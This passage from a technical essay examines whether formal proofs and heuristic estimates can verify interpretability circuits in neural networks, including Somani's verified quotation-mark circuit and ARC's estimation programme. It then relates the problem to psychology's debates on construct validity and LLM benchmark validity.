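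Stability doesn't imply faithfulness, because a search that ignores its data and always returns the same useless neuron is perfectly stable. The certified circuits in the experiments are a less artificial example. On images that people selected because classifiers mislabel them, the full ResNet-101 model is right 7 percent of the time and the circuits reach 94 percent, so the circuits' output must differ from the model's on at least 87 percent of these images on average. Anani and colleagues present this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. That may be true, but they test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100 percent.

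The language results are easier to interpret. GPT-2 small and the certified circuit both answer essentially every ordinary IOI prompt correctly. The certified circuit uses 12.9 percent of the edges, compared with 30 percent for the circuit found by the same search without certification. Leaving out unstable components seems to remove many edges that aren't needed for the task.

### Why none of these theorems implies another

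A toy model is enough to separate the three properties. Its input x is a random number between 0 and 1, and it has three components:

$$u_1 = x, \qquad u_2 = x, \qquad u_3 = 0$$

The model outputs the largest of the three, which is always x, and answers "yes" if the output is above 0.5. With everything else set to zero, u1 alone reproduces the model exactly, and so does u2. On its own, u3 always outputs 0, which can be off by as much as 1. We can now vary the right answer and the way a search picks its circuit:

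| The right answer is "yes" when | Circuit that the search reports | Model's accuracy | Does the circuit match the model? | Is the circuit stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is above 0.5 | u3 if the dataset has an odd number of examples, otherwise nothing | 100% | No | No |
| x is at most 0.5 | u1 if the number is odd, otherwise u2 | 0% | Yes | No |
| x is at most 0.5 | Always u3 | 0% | No | Yes |

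Each row has exactly one of the three properties, so none implies another. Choosing by odd and even numbers is contrived, but a real search could also switch between two equally good duplicates after a small change in the data.

A theorem about a model's accuracy can be combined with a theorem about a circuit's agreement with the model if both cover the same model and the same inputs. For example, if the model is right on at least 95 percent of inputs, and the circuit makes the same choice as the model on every input, then the circuit is also right on at least 95 percent. But the accuracy bounds for Max-of-K cover every sequence that a toy transformer can read, while the agreement results cover small regions around particular images.

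### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on Max-of-K, thinks that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to put a worst-case limit on every interaction between the parts of a network, even those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, if we treat the decimal digits of pi as random, we can easily estimate that a tenth of them are zeros, but this is much harder to prove.

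ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation. It starts from the assumption that there is no structure, for example that two quantities are independent, and the estimate is revised whenever someone points out structure that matters. For Max-of-K, this means approximating the errors instead of assuming the worst about them. These estimates are much closer to the models' true accuracy than the lower bounds.

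ARC measures how much such an explanation explains by counting bits of surprise. In its example, a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs outputs TRUE in all 256 possible cases. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, or 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit for the explanation but makes TRUE the likelier output, which reduces the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that the lower half of the circuit is the exact negation of the upper half takes 23 bits altogether and leaves no surprise in the output, since either a statement or its negation is always true. The best explanation in this case is also a proof, but ARC doesn't require that in general.

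ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the programme as a conjecture. For every architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is a short explanation, such that the estimator does at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time, at every level of precision. The estimator has to derive its estimates from the network's structure instead of generalising from samples. An explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over a family of related questions. The explanation can be as long as the network and just as unreadable, so even complete success might not produce a circuit that a person could understand.

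Replacing a proof with an estimate gives up the guarantee. ARC considers a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, far too small to measure by sampling. If they always occur together, the probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. ARC would say that this connection is structure and that a good explanation has to include it. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the search finds structure. A critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that a search with limited capacity would use it on a hidden tendency that doesn't affect the model's performance. An ARC researcher also acknowledges that the organisation has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" reasoning it requires, and that an estimator can do terribly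 when its assumptions are wrong.

So far, heuristic explanations haven't scaled to realistic models either. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents such a method, but only for networks with random weights. For trained networks, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on a 432-parameter model from *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models it released in January 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

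Gross and colleagues themselves propose heuristic guarantees as a possible way around accumulating errors, so the two sides are closer than this suggests. For circuits, the choice between an estimate and a proof depends on the claim. An estimate can support a claim about how often a circuit agrees with a large model, where a worst-case bound may well be useless. But it can't establish that they agree on every input, even if it correctly puts the probability of disagreement at 10⁻¹⁸.

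## A quotation-mark circuit proved on 1,280 prompts

Somani proves agreement on every input for one small circuit, whose specification is short enough to write out in full. The task is to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a model that does this in two steps. An early MLP detects the opening quote and records its type, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing quote.

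That paper looks for the smallest circuit whose average loss stays below a limit, usually 0.15. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 percent for the right quote, and it leaves room for some wrong choices. Somani allows none:

| Slot | Somani's choice |
|---|---|
| Circuit C | Three edges in a rebuilt network of GPT-2 small's size |
| Inputs D | 1,280 listed prompts |
| Ablation a | Every other edge contributes zero |
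| Output projection π | Which of two tokens, the single or the double quote, has the higher logit |
| Relation R | The same choice as a reference program on every prompt |

The reference program returns the quotation mark that closes the open one. Somani also published a hash of each prompt, a short code computed from its text, so that others can detect any later change to the domain.

### Four properties

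Let ŷ_C(x) be the circuit's choice between the two quotes on prompt x, P(x) the program's choice, and C∖e the circuit without edge e. Somani proves four things about the circuit:

| Property | What it says |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | ŷ_C(x) = P(x) for every x in D |
| Invariance | ŷ_C(x) = ŷ_C(x′) for every pair of prompts that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task |
| Edge necessity | For each edge e, there is some x in D where C∖e and C choose differently |
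| Robustness | The choice stays the same if each number in the final residual stream changes by at most ε |

Invariance adds little here. The program gives the same answer to any two prompts that open with the same kind of quotation mark, so a circuit that always matches the program's output does too. Invariance would be more useful for a task without a reference program.

An edge counts as necessary if removing it makes the circuit fail on at least one prompt in D. For example, if the circuit always answers with a single quote once an edge is removed, that edge is necessary, because some prompts in D need a double quote. Even if every edge in the circuit is necessary, there may be a smaller circuit elsewhere in the network, and the whole network may not need a given edge.

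### Proof by failing to find a counterexample

To prove equivalence, Somani gives a solver the opposite claim:

$$\exists x \in D:\; \hat y_C(x) \neq P(x)$$

The solver decides whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution. Here, a solution is a prompt on which the circuit and the program disagree. If the solver finds one, that prompt is a counterexample to the equivalence claim. If it proves there is none, the claim is true for all of D.

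A solver can do this without trying every case. Suppose that a circuit's logit for the single quote minus its logit for the double quote is

$$g = 2s + 0.5c$$

where s is 1 if the string opened with a single quote and −1 if it opened with a double quote, and c is some number between −1 and 1 that depends on the text in between. The circuit should choose the single quote when s is 1. A counterexample of that kind would need 2 + 0.5c ≤ 0, so c would have to be −4 or lower, which is impossible. By the same reasoning, a counterexample with s = −1 would need c to be at least 4. This covers infinitely many values of c in two steps. If the text counted for 3c instead of 0.5c, the first inequality would have solutions, and the solver might return c = −1.

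To use a solver on a neural network, a researcher has to translate the network into such formulas, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains how. Some components are easier to translate than others. Somani uses LeakyReLU, an activation function that multiplies negative numbers by a constant and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the solver only has to consider two linear cases. The usual components of GPT-2 involve exponentials and square roots, which are much harder. Even with easier components, *VeriFlow* (2024) notes that the time needed to prove a property is the main drawback of these solvers.

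A third possible outcome is that the verifier can't decide. Somani at first replaced GPT-2's normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream, with a version built from linear pieces. To certify robustness, the verifier had to show that a disturbance couldn't move the network from one piece to another. In one retrained small model, it couldn't show this for half the prompts in each task. Somani found no disturbance that changed the model's choice, so the claim may well have been true. The verifier did produce a proof for a matched model without normalisation.

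### The robustness radius

Without normalisation at the end, robustness reduces to a short calculation. Let r be the final residual stream, a the quote that the circuit chooses and b the other one. Each token has an output vector w, and its logit is the dot product of w and r (plus a constant, if the model has one). The margin m is the logit of a minus the logit of b. If a disturbance η changes the stream from r to r + η, the new margin is

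$$m' = m + (w_a - w_b)\cdot \eta$$

Each number in η can be anything from −ε to ε. The worst disturbance uses the full ε on every number and always picks the sign that hurts a:

$$m' \;\ge\; m - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_{a,i} - w_{b,i}|$$

The sum is the L1 distance between the two output vectors, written ‖w_a − w_b‖₁. The choice is therefore safe as long as ε is below

$$\rho = \frac{m}{\|w_a - w_b\|_1}$$

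This is the robustness radius. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves the same bound for linear classifiers.

Suppose the stream has only three numbers, r = (1, −0.5, 1), and the output vectors are (2, −1, 0.5) for the single quote and (0.5, 1, 0) for the double quote. Their difference is (1.5, −2, 0.5), so the margin is 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3. The L1 distance is 1.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 4, and dividing the margin by it gives a radius of 3/4. The worst disturbance of that size turns r into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and the two quotes then tie. Any smaller disturbance leaves the single quote ahead.

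A real model has many more numbers to disturb, which makes the radius smaller. With 768 numbers and an average difference of 0.1 between the output vectors, the L1 distance is 76.8, so a margin of 3 gives a radius of 3/76.8, or about 0.039.

The radius ρ is how much each number in the final stream can change without changing the circuit's choice. Changing one word of the prompt may move the stream much further than that. If restoring all the ablated components changed each number by less than ρ, the full network would have to make the same choice as the circuit. But restoring them would probably change the stream by far more, and Somani doesn't claim that the radius covers the full network.

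### Near misses on fresh prompts

The method worked well on a very small model. Somani trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a 32-token vocabulary on two tasks, closing quotes and choosing between square and curly closing brackets. Each task had 128 possible inputs. The verifier proved all four properties for both the quote circuit, which had three edges, and the bracket circuit, which had six.

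Encoding a circuit directly was no longer practical at the size of GPT-2 small, in large part because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the prompt, which makes the formulas nonlinear. Somani therefore looked for sparse circuits in a model of this size that would make the right choice on every prompt, including prompts not used in the search.

Somani used a development set to choose the circuit and the program, and only then looked at a fresh set of prompts. Each fresh set could be used only once, so another attempt required new prompts. Sparse circuits that were perfect on the development prompts scored 247 out of 256, 255 out of 256 and 511 out of 512 on fresh ones.

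Two of these three circuits would pass a standard of 99 percent agreement, but Somani counted all three as failures. Several bracket circuits had failed on only one prompt, apparently because their scores for the competing outputs were nearly tied there. Before the next attempt, Somani therefore changed the search to select the circuit whose smallest margin between those scores was widest, rather than the circuit with the fewest edges.

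The new rule still didn't give a pair of sparse, exact circuits. The quote circuit got one fresh prompt wrong. The bracket circuit got them all right, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it doesn't show which heads the task depends on. Somani reports the bracket circuit's full size instead of presenting it as a success.

### A program in place of attention

After failing to find an exact sparse circuit, Somani built one. In a few selected attention heads, Somani used a short symbolic program to replace the step that determines where to attend. Such programs select positions using rules about the tokens and their places in the prompt. The heads still use ordinary weights to transform what they read. Somani retrained these weights to work with the program and froze all the others.

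Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) also replaced attention heads with programs in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, but judged the programs by average similarity. They had a language model write Python programs that imitate the attention patterns of GPT-2 and other models. The best program for each GPT-2 head overlapped with the real pattern by 69 percent on average. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three models raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent on average. Somani requires a program to produce the right choice on every prompt in the domain, and treats overlap only as a diagnostic because different attention patterns can lead to the same choice.

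Retraining can also make a program unnecessary. In earlier experiments on small models, Somani found that training on the task alone could teach the rest of the network to do the job without the program. Penalising this sometimes just moved the mechanism to another head. The programs from Hayes and colleagues raise a similar question. On their question-answering benchmarks, GPT-2 did about equally well whether they replaced heads with programs or deleted the heads, until they had changed roughly half of them.

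Freezing the other weights prevents new routes of this kind. The retrained weights affect the output only through the selected heads' contributions, so if we set those contributions to zero, the network computes the same output before and after retraining. If the retrained network can close quotes without the selected heads, the original network could too.

Somani verified all four properties of the resulting three-edge circuit on all 1,280 prompts, which took 67 seconds. For each prompt, the verifier ran the program, worked out which of the two LeakyReLU cases applied to each neuron, and calculated the logits as exact fractions. This avoids rounding errors, but it means the proof applies to an exact version of the circuit, not to the rounded arithmetic a computer normally uses to run it. On eight prompts, Somani also gave the solver the full set of formulas, and the results matched.

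The 1,280 prompts are all the development and fresh prompts from the previous round of attempts. Somani used them to choose the program, retrain the weights, extract the circuit and verify it. There was no held-out test this time, so the perfect score doesn't measure how well the circuit would do on new prompts.

### The backup route

The theorem concerns the three edges with everything else set to zero. The full rebuilt network also contains the frozen weights, which the verifier never encodes. When Somani switched off the selected heads and ran the rest of the network on the same prompts, it still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 (98.1 percent).

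So the network has a backup route that does nearly the whole task without the program. On most prompts, either the program or the backup would be enough. This undermines the natural reading of the result, which is that the network closes quotes by running the program. It doesn't contradict the proof of edge necessity, because that proof is about removing an edge from a circuit that has no backup. The argument about frozen weights implies that the backup route also existed before the retraining.

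Somani had argued in an essay, *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, that formal search would expose such bypasses by finding a counterexample. It didn't here, because the query covered only three edges and so couldn't show what the others do. Somani found the route by ordinary ablation. A solver could search for a bypass only if the rest of the network were encoded too, and it was too large for that.

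The proof also doesn't show how the original model does the task. The program works after Somani installs it, but the trained heads may have used a different method. Somani says that the result "does not verify unmodified GPT-2", and hasn't yet tested the approach on ordinary pretrained models with standard attention. The original model gives indirect evidence at best, because its sparse circuits came close to an exact match but failed on a few prompts.

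A proof about the rebuilt circuit is more relevant than one about the original to someone who plans to use the rebuilt network. But even this user has to look beyond the circuit, because the frozen weights still run and can affect the output.

The specification only requires the circuit to rank one quotation mark above the other, so the theorem would still hold if a comma had a higher logit than both. The theorem also covers only the listed prompts. Somani gives a counterexample outside that set, so the equivalence doesn't extend to every prompt about closing quotes.

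### A refuted program

Somani also tested programs as explanations of existing circuits, without installing them. These circuits were too hard to encode directly, so Somani trained a small surrogate network to imitate each one over a limited set of inputs. The solver then looked for an input on which the program and the surrogate disagreed. The program explains the original model only if, on the same domain, the circuit agrees with the model, the surrogate with the circuit, and the program with the surrogate.

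For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that a compact program matched the surrogate on every input. For a quote circuit, the best program matched every example in the task dataset, but the solver found a counterexample: a double quote between two exclamation marks. The program gave a double quote, which looks like the right answer, while the circuit and the surrogate both gave a single quote.

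The program failed as an explanation because it gave a sensible answer where the circuit didn't. The solver's result rules out every program in the family Somani searched. Those programs used simple devices such as counters and switches, and a more complicated program might still match the circuit.

### Why not just run all the prompts?

With only 1,280 prompts, anyone could check equivalence by running the circuit on each one and comparing its choice with the program's. Somani accepts this, but says the solver is useful because it can handle other kinds of claim in the same framework. It can look for a prompt that shows an edge is necessary, return counterexamples to failed explanations, and prove robustness against infinitely many disturbances.

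This reply works better for the method in general than for the three-edge circuit. Testing whether each of the circuit's edges is necessary means running three smaller circuits on the same 1,280 prompts. Testing invariance only requires comparing answers that are already known. Robustness involves infinitely many disturbances, but the formula for the radius reduces the check to one division per prompt. Somani reports that the final comparisons took no measurable solver time, because the construction had reduced the problem to exact arithmetic.

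Running every prompt is still a proof, and the exact fractions rule out rounding errors when two logits are close. The objection shows that the result depends more on choosing a finite domain and having a simple rebuilt circuit than on the solver.

A larger domain would require a solver. A template with five open slots and 1,000 possible words for each has 10¹⁵ prompts. At 0.04 seconds per prompt, about the speed of Somani's verification, checking them one at a time would take more than a million years. A solver could treat the words as unknowns and cover every prompt in one query, but Somani hasn't shown that this is practical for a network of GPT-2's size.

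## The dispute in psychology over defining what a test measures

Somani wrote a program, listed 1,280 prompts, and defined closing a quotation mark as matching the program on those prompts. That made the claim exact, but other people may mean something else by closing a quotation mark. Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for a century. A test has a fixed procedure and yields a definite score, but the attribute it is named after, such as intelligence or anxiety, is much vaguer. Psychologists disagree about whether the procedure can define the attribute and, if it can't, what makes a test valid.

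### Concepts as procedures

Operationalism is the view that a measurement procedure can define the attribute it measures. Its best-known advocate, the physicist Bridgman (1927), wrote in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that a "concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". To find the length of a house lot, we lay a measuring rod along it repeatedly and count. A surveyor who sights along beams of light uses a different procedure, and has to assume that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds. Bridgman calls the first "tactual" length and the second "optical" length, and thinks that strictly they should have different names. Physicists can defend using one name for convenience because the two procedures give the same number, within error, wherever both apply.

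Bridgman's motive came from relativity. Physicists had assumed that two events either happen at the same time or don't. Einstein asked how an observer would find out, and showed that whether the events are simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought that physicists would have been ready for this if they had always tied their concepts to measurements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he also knew the problem from his own laboratory, where he reached pressures so high that every existing gauge failed.

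Psychology had a similar slogan four years before Bridgman's book, when Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test." Army psychologists had reported that the average American had a mental age of about fourteen, and the public was alarmed. Boring replied that intelligence as the tests measure it stops growing in adolescence, much as height does a little later, while skill and knowledge probably keep accumulating. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, and the narrow definition was meant to stop people from reading too much into a score.

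Boring also meant the definition to be provisional, until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He already goes beyond it in the same essay when he explains that different tests correlate because they share a "common factor", and treats that factor as intelligence. If each test defined its own concept, psychologists would have no reason to look for one thing that they all measure.

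### A test that can't be wrong

Suppose a publisher prints five wrong answers in the scoring key of an intelligence test. Most people would say that the test now measures intelligence less well. A strict operationalist has to say that the test with the misprinted key is a new procedure, which defines a new concept and measures it perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with the general point that if a concept means nothing more than the method used to measure it, the method is automatically valid and it makes no sense to ask whether it works.

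The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that defining a concept by the test that measures it produces too many concepts. Ten intelligence tests, each with an oral and a written form and two scoring rules, would give forty kinds of intelligence. Hempel thought this would defeat one aim of science, which is to account for many observations with a few connected ideas.

Bridgman had a reasonable answer to Hempel. He didn't deny that two procedures might measure the same thing, but he wanted someone to show that they did before anyone relied on it. He answered the first objection less successfully, and in 1938 he admitted that the remark about synonymy was "obviously going too far" when taken out of context.

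Later operationists in psychology asked for several procedures that converge on one concept. This helps only if there is reason to think the procedures measure the same thing. *Operationism again* points out that a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly can both read 37, which does not show that they measure the same thing.

Researchers still use a more modest version of the operational definition. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, measured hunger by the time since the last feeding. He needed something he could control in an experiment, and he didn't deny that hunger was also a feeling. If an operational definition is only a working rule like this, it is again possible for the test to be wrong, because the word means more than the rule.

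### Two kinds of theoretical term

In 1948 Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl argued that psychologists were using words like "hunger" in two ways without noticing. An intervening variable summarises relations between things that psychologists can observe. Suppose that a rat's hunger h depends on the hours t since it last ate, and its running speed v depends on h:

$$h = g(t), \qquad v = f(h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = f(g(t))$$

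Hunger does not appear in the last equation. The word is a convenient shorthand, particularly when there are many causes and many responses, but it adds no claim about what is inside the rat. If the equations fit, no further fact about the rat could make the use of the word mistaken.

A hypothetical construct does add such a claim. If "hunger" refers to a state of the rat's tissues and no such state exists, the theory of hunger is false even if the equation for running speed is exactly right. The biographical article *Paul E. Meehl* quotes the 1948 paper as saying that these constructs involve terms "not wholly reducible to empirical terms" and have "surplus meaning". An operationist should be comfortable with intervening variables and wary of hypothetical constructs.

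MacCorquodale and Meehl allowed both kinds. They worried about writers who introduce a term as a harmless summary and later use it to name a hidden cause without giving any extra evidence for that cause.

### A network of laws

Seven years later, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Meehl and the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach asked how to validate a test when there is nothing better to check it against. A hiring test can be checked against later job performance, but they pointed out that anxiety has no such criterion. A psychiatrist's rating may be no better than the test, since the psychiatrist also sees only a sample of the patient's behaviour. They also found Tolman's kind of definition inadequate, because the time since an animal last ate leaves out how much energy it has used.

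Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it appears. They call the whole system of laws a nomological network. Some of the laws connect constructs to each other, and others connect constructs to things that people can observe. Without any laws of the second kind, the network would make no testable predictions. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave in the way predicted by the network for a measure of that construct.

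Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation as a statement about sweating, but it does if someone says that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic aspiration, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

More results help to decide what X measures. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly a person thinks under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety score higher than patients with depression, who score higher than people with no diagnosis. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values. These absent correlations matter as much as the others, because they are hard to explain if X measures aspiration.

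A network can also lead people to reject the standard by which they first judged a test. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. But thermometers proved more consistent than touch, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands, so nobody now corrects a thermometer by touching the object. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same change in intelligence tests, which psychologists first valued because the scores matched teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers thought the child stupid, a psychologist would accept the score and ask what had gone wrong at school.

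They rarely expect to find a single number for validity, but they think it can sometimes be bounded. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two tests have in common, so at least 16 percent of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound is 36 percent. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 percent of the reliable variance.

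The main weakness of the account is that a failed prediction can mean that the test doesn't measure the construct, that the network is wrong, or that the experiment was poor. A researcher who likes the test can always blame the theory. Cronbach and Meehl see the danger ("This way lies delusion") and require fresh data for any revised theory. But they also accept that changing the network redefines the construct, so after enough revisions it may be unclear whether the evidence validates the test as a measure of the original construct or of a different one.

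The networks are also incomplete. Cronbach and Meehl say that we'll know what anxiety is when we know all the laws involving it, and that until then its meaning stays partly open. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have used networks to quantify validity, and that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. This is a criticism of the profession more than of the theory, but a standard that hardly anyone meets can't have ensured the validity of many tests.

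### Separating the trait from the method

Two tests can correlate because they measure the same attribute, or because they measure it in the same way. For example, people who tend to agree with any statement they are given will score high on several questionnaires. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to tell the difference. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

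This invented example measures anxiety and academic aspiration by two methods, self-reports and friends' ratings. The numbers on the diagonal are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure is when repeated.

| | Anxiety, self | Aspiration, self | Anxiety, friends | Aspiration, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, self | 0.85 | | | |
| Aspiration, self | 0.56 | 0.85 | | |
| Anxiety, friends | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.85 | |
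| Aspiration, friends | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

Self-reported anxiety correlates 0.36 with friends' ratings of anxiety. Campbell and Fiske call this kind of agreement convergent validity. They also require discriminant validity, meaning a measure should correlate less with measures of other traits. The 0.36 is well above 0.07, the correlation when both the trait and the method differ, but below 0.56, the correlation between anxiety and aspiration on the same questionnaire. These scores therefore depend more on the method used to collect them than on whether a person is anxious.

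The numbers come from a simple model, in which every score combines a trait T, a method effect M and random error e:

$$\text{score} = 0.6\,T + 0.7\,M + e$$

T and M are independent, each with a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 0.15, the two methods are unrelated, and the two traits correlate at 0.2. Two measures of one trait by different methods then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Measures of the two traits by the same method correlate at 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.56. A researcher with only the questionnaire would see a reliable test and a strong link between anxiety and aspiration. But the trait accounts for only 36 percent of the variance in each score, and most of the correlation between the anxiety and aspiration scores comes from the shared questionnaire.

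Campbell and Fiske found that few of the published matrices they examined met all of their conditions. Their approach also can't distinguish a trait from a bias that both methods share, which could arise, for instance, if friends mostly repeat what people say about themselves.

### One name or two

Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two tests measure the same thing because they have the same name. The term goes back to Edward Thorndike in 1904. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the "jangle fallacy", the assumption that two tests measure different things because their names differ. His example was intelligence and school achievement, which the tests of the time barely distinguished.

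Bridgman's rule prevents the jingle fallacy by giving every procedure its own name. Followed literally, it would often produce the jangle fallacy, because forty tests of what might be one ability would have forty names.

Correlations help with both fallacies, but people have to read them with reliability in mind. Two tests of exactly the same attribute, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70 and unrelated errors, will correlate only at

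$$\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.70} \approx 0.75$$

Someone who sees a correlation of 0.75 between two tests and concludes that they must differ in a quarter of their content, or nearly half of their variance, may be committing the jangle fallacy. But even a perfect correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same attribute. If everyone in a sample is as ambitious as they are anxious, no correlation in that sample can separate the two attributes. A different sample might, or an experiment that changes one of them.

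### Validity as an argument

Cronbach and Meehl remarked in passing that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick made this idea the centre of his theory in 1989. He defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation or use of scores. A mathematics test might support the conclusion that a pupil is ready for algebra without supporting any conclusion about general reasoning, so there is no single answer to whether the test is valid.

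According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), in the modern framework the evidence can come from five sources: the content of the test, how people arrive at their answers, how the items relate to each other, how scores relate to other variables, and the consequences of using the test. The last is contentious. Messick thought that harm to some group can reveal a flaw in the interpretation of the scores. For example, if a mathematics test keeps good mathematicians out of a course because its questions use difficult English, the scores partly reflect skill in English, and it is a mistake to call them mathematical ability.

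Michael Kane turned this into a procedure. The researcher writes out the steps from performance to conclusion and defends each one. For the algebra test, the first step goes from a pupil's answers to a score, which requires a sensible marking scheme. The second goes from that score to the score the pupil would get on similar questions, and the third goes from test questions to the work in an algebra class. The last is the decision to admit the pupil, which also depends on whether pupils with low scores do better elsewhere. One bad step spoils the argument, even if the evidence for the others is excellent.

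An advantage of Kane's version is that less ambitious claims need less evidence. A school that uses the test only to predict grades doesn't have to say what mathematical ability is.

Critics such as Denny Borsboom reply that this makes validity far too broad. A thermometer measures temperature whether or not an employer uses the reading fairly when deciding on sick leave. Fair use matters, but it is a separate, ethical question. The critics also object that one can assess a long chain of inferences without learning what the score measures. Kane partly concedes this. He distinguishes observable attributes from theoretical constructs, and thinks an argument about a construct usually needs a nomological network as well.

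### Validity as causation

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract. The definition does not include a nomological network, the use of the test or the consequences of that use.

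The argument for the first condition is that measuring requires something to measure. Eighteenth-century chemists had a theory that burning released a substance called phlogiston, and the theory made several successful predictions. A phlogiston test could have fitted into the theory's network well enough, but it would not have measured phlogiston, because phlogiston does not exist.

The second condition is there because correlation is too weak a requirement. Tall people tend to be heavy, so bathroom scale readings correlate with height, but the scale doesn't measure height. A defender of networks can reply that a good network would expose this. Someone who steps on the scale with a heavy backpack gets a higher reading without getting taller, and Cronbach and Meehl list experiments of this kind among their methods. This reply answers the bathroom scale example well, but it doesn't address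 phlogiston, where the network itself was mistaken.

Some of the disagreement arises because the writers are answering different questions. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003) distinguish what it means for a test to be valid from how to know that it is, how to investigate it and when to use the scores. Cronbach and Meehl say a lot about how to know, and Messick and Kane about when to use the scores. Someone who accepts the causal definition can still collect evidence in all the ways these four writers recommend. But the definition changes the priorities, because Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study the processes by which the attribute affects the score, rather than correlations with other attributes.

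But the two sides disagree about whether a construct has to refer to something. Cronbach and Meehl allow constructs that are little more than summaries of behaviour, while the causal account excludes them. One example is an index of social status built from income, education and occupation. Income is usually understood to partly make up status, so status can't cause income. The index may be useful and may predict health very well, but on the causal definition it is hard to see how it could be a valid measurement of anything.

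For psychological attributes, the first condition, that the attribute exists, is also very hard to establish. Nobody has discovered what reasoning ability is the way physicists discovered what temperature is. Borsboom can answer that a definition doesn't have to be easy to check. I think this is right, but "valid if the attribute exists" doesn't much help a test publisher decide what to print in the manual.

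The second condition may be too easy to satisfy. In the model behind the matrix, anxiety causes some of the variation in the questionnaire scores, so the questionnaire is valid for measuring anxiety. But it is equally valid for measuring people's habits in filling in questionnaires, which affect the scores more. The definition therefore needs a second idea, the quality of a measurement, to determine which of two valid tests is better. This second idea covers much of what other theories include in validity.

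### Do benchmarks need a network?

The same positions have reappeared in a dispute about language models. Developers test a model on a benchmark, a standard set of questions, and report the score as evidence of a capability such as reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that developers should first say how reasoning relates to other capabilities.

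He argues by elimination. The causal account requires reasoning to exist inside the model and produce the scores, and he finds it unclear what that would mean. Interpretability research has found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning in general. The inferential account of Messick and Kane avoids this problem but does too little to specify what reasoning is. The network account gives the word "reasoning" a meaning without requiring a claim about what exists.

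Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported model of human abilities that places narrow tasks below broad capabilities. Reasoning, for example, covers tasks such as continuing a number sequence. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, check that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task, and average the results into a reasoning score. They would then compare scores across many models. Reasoning should correlate with working memory and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. If models are excellent at reasoning but poor at working memory, as some studies suggest, either the benchmarks or the theory must change.

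Borsboom wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that any causal structure will show up in correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. Even without a causal structure, a good fit gives some reason to use the vocabulary. He adds that networks should work better for language models than for people, because researchers can easily give the same model hundreds of tests.

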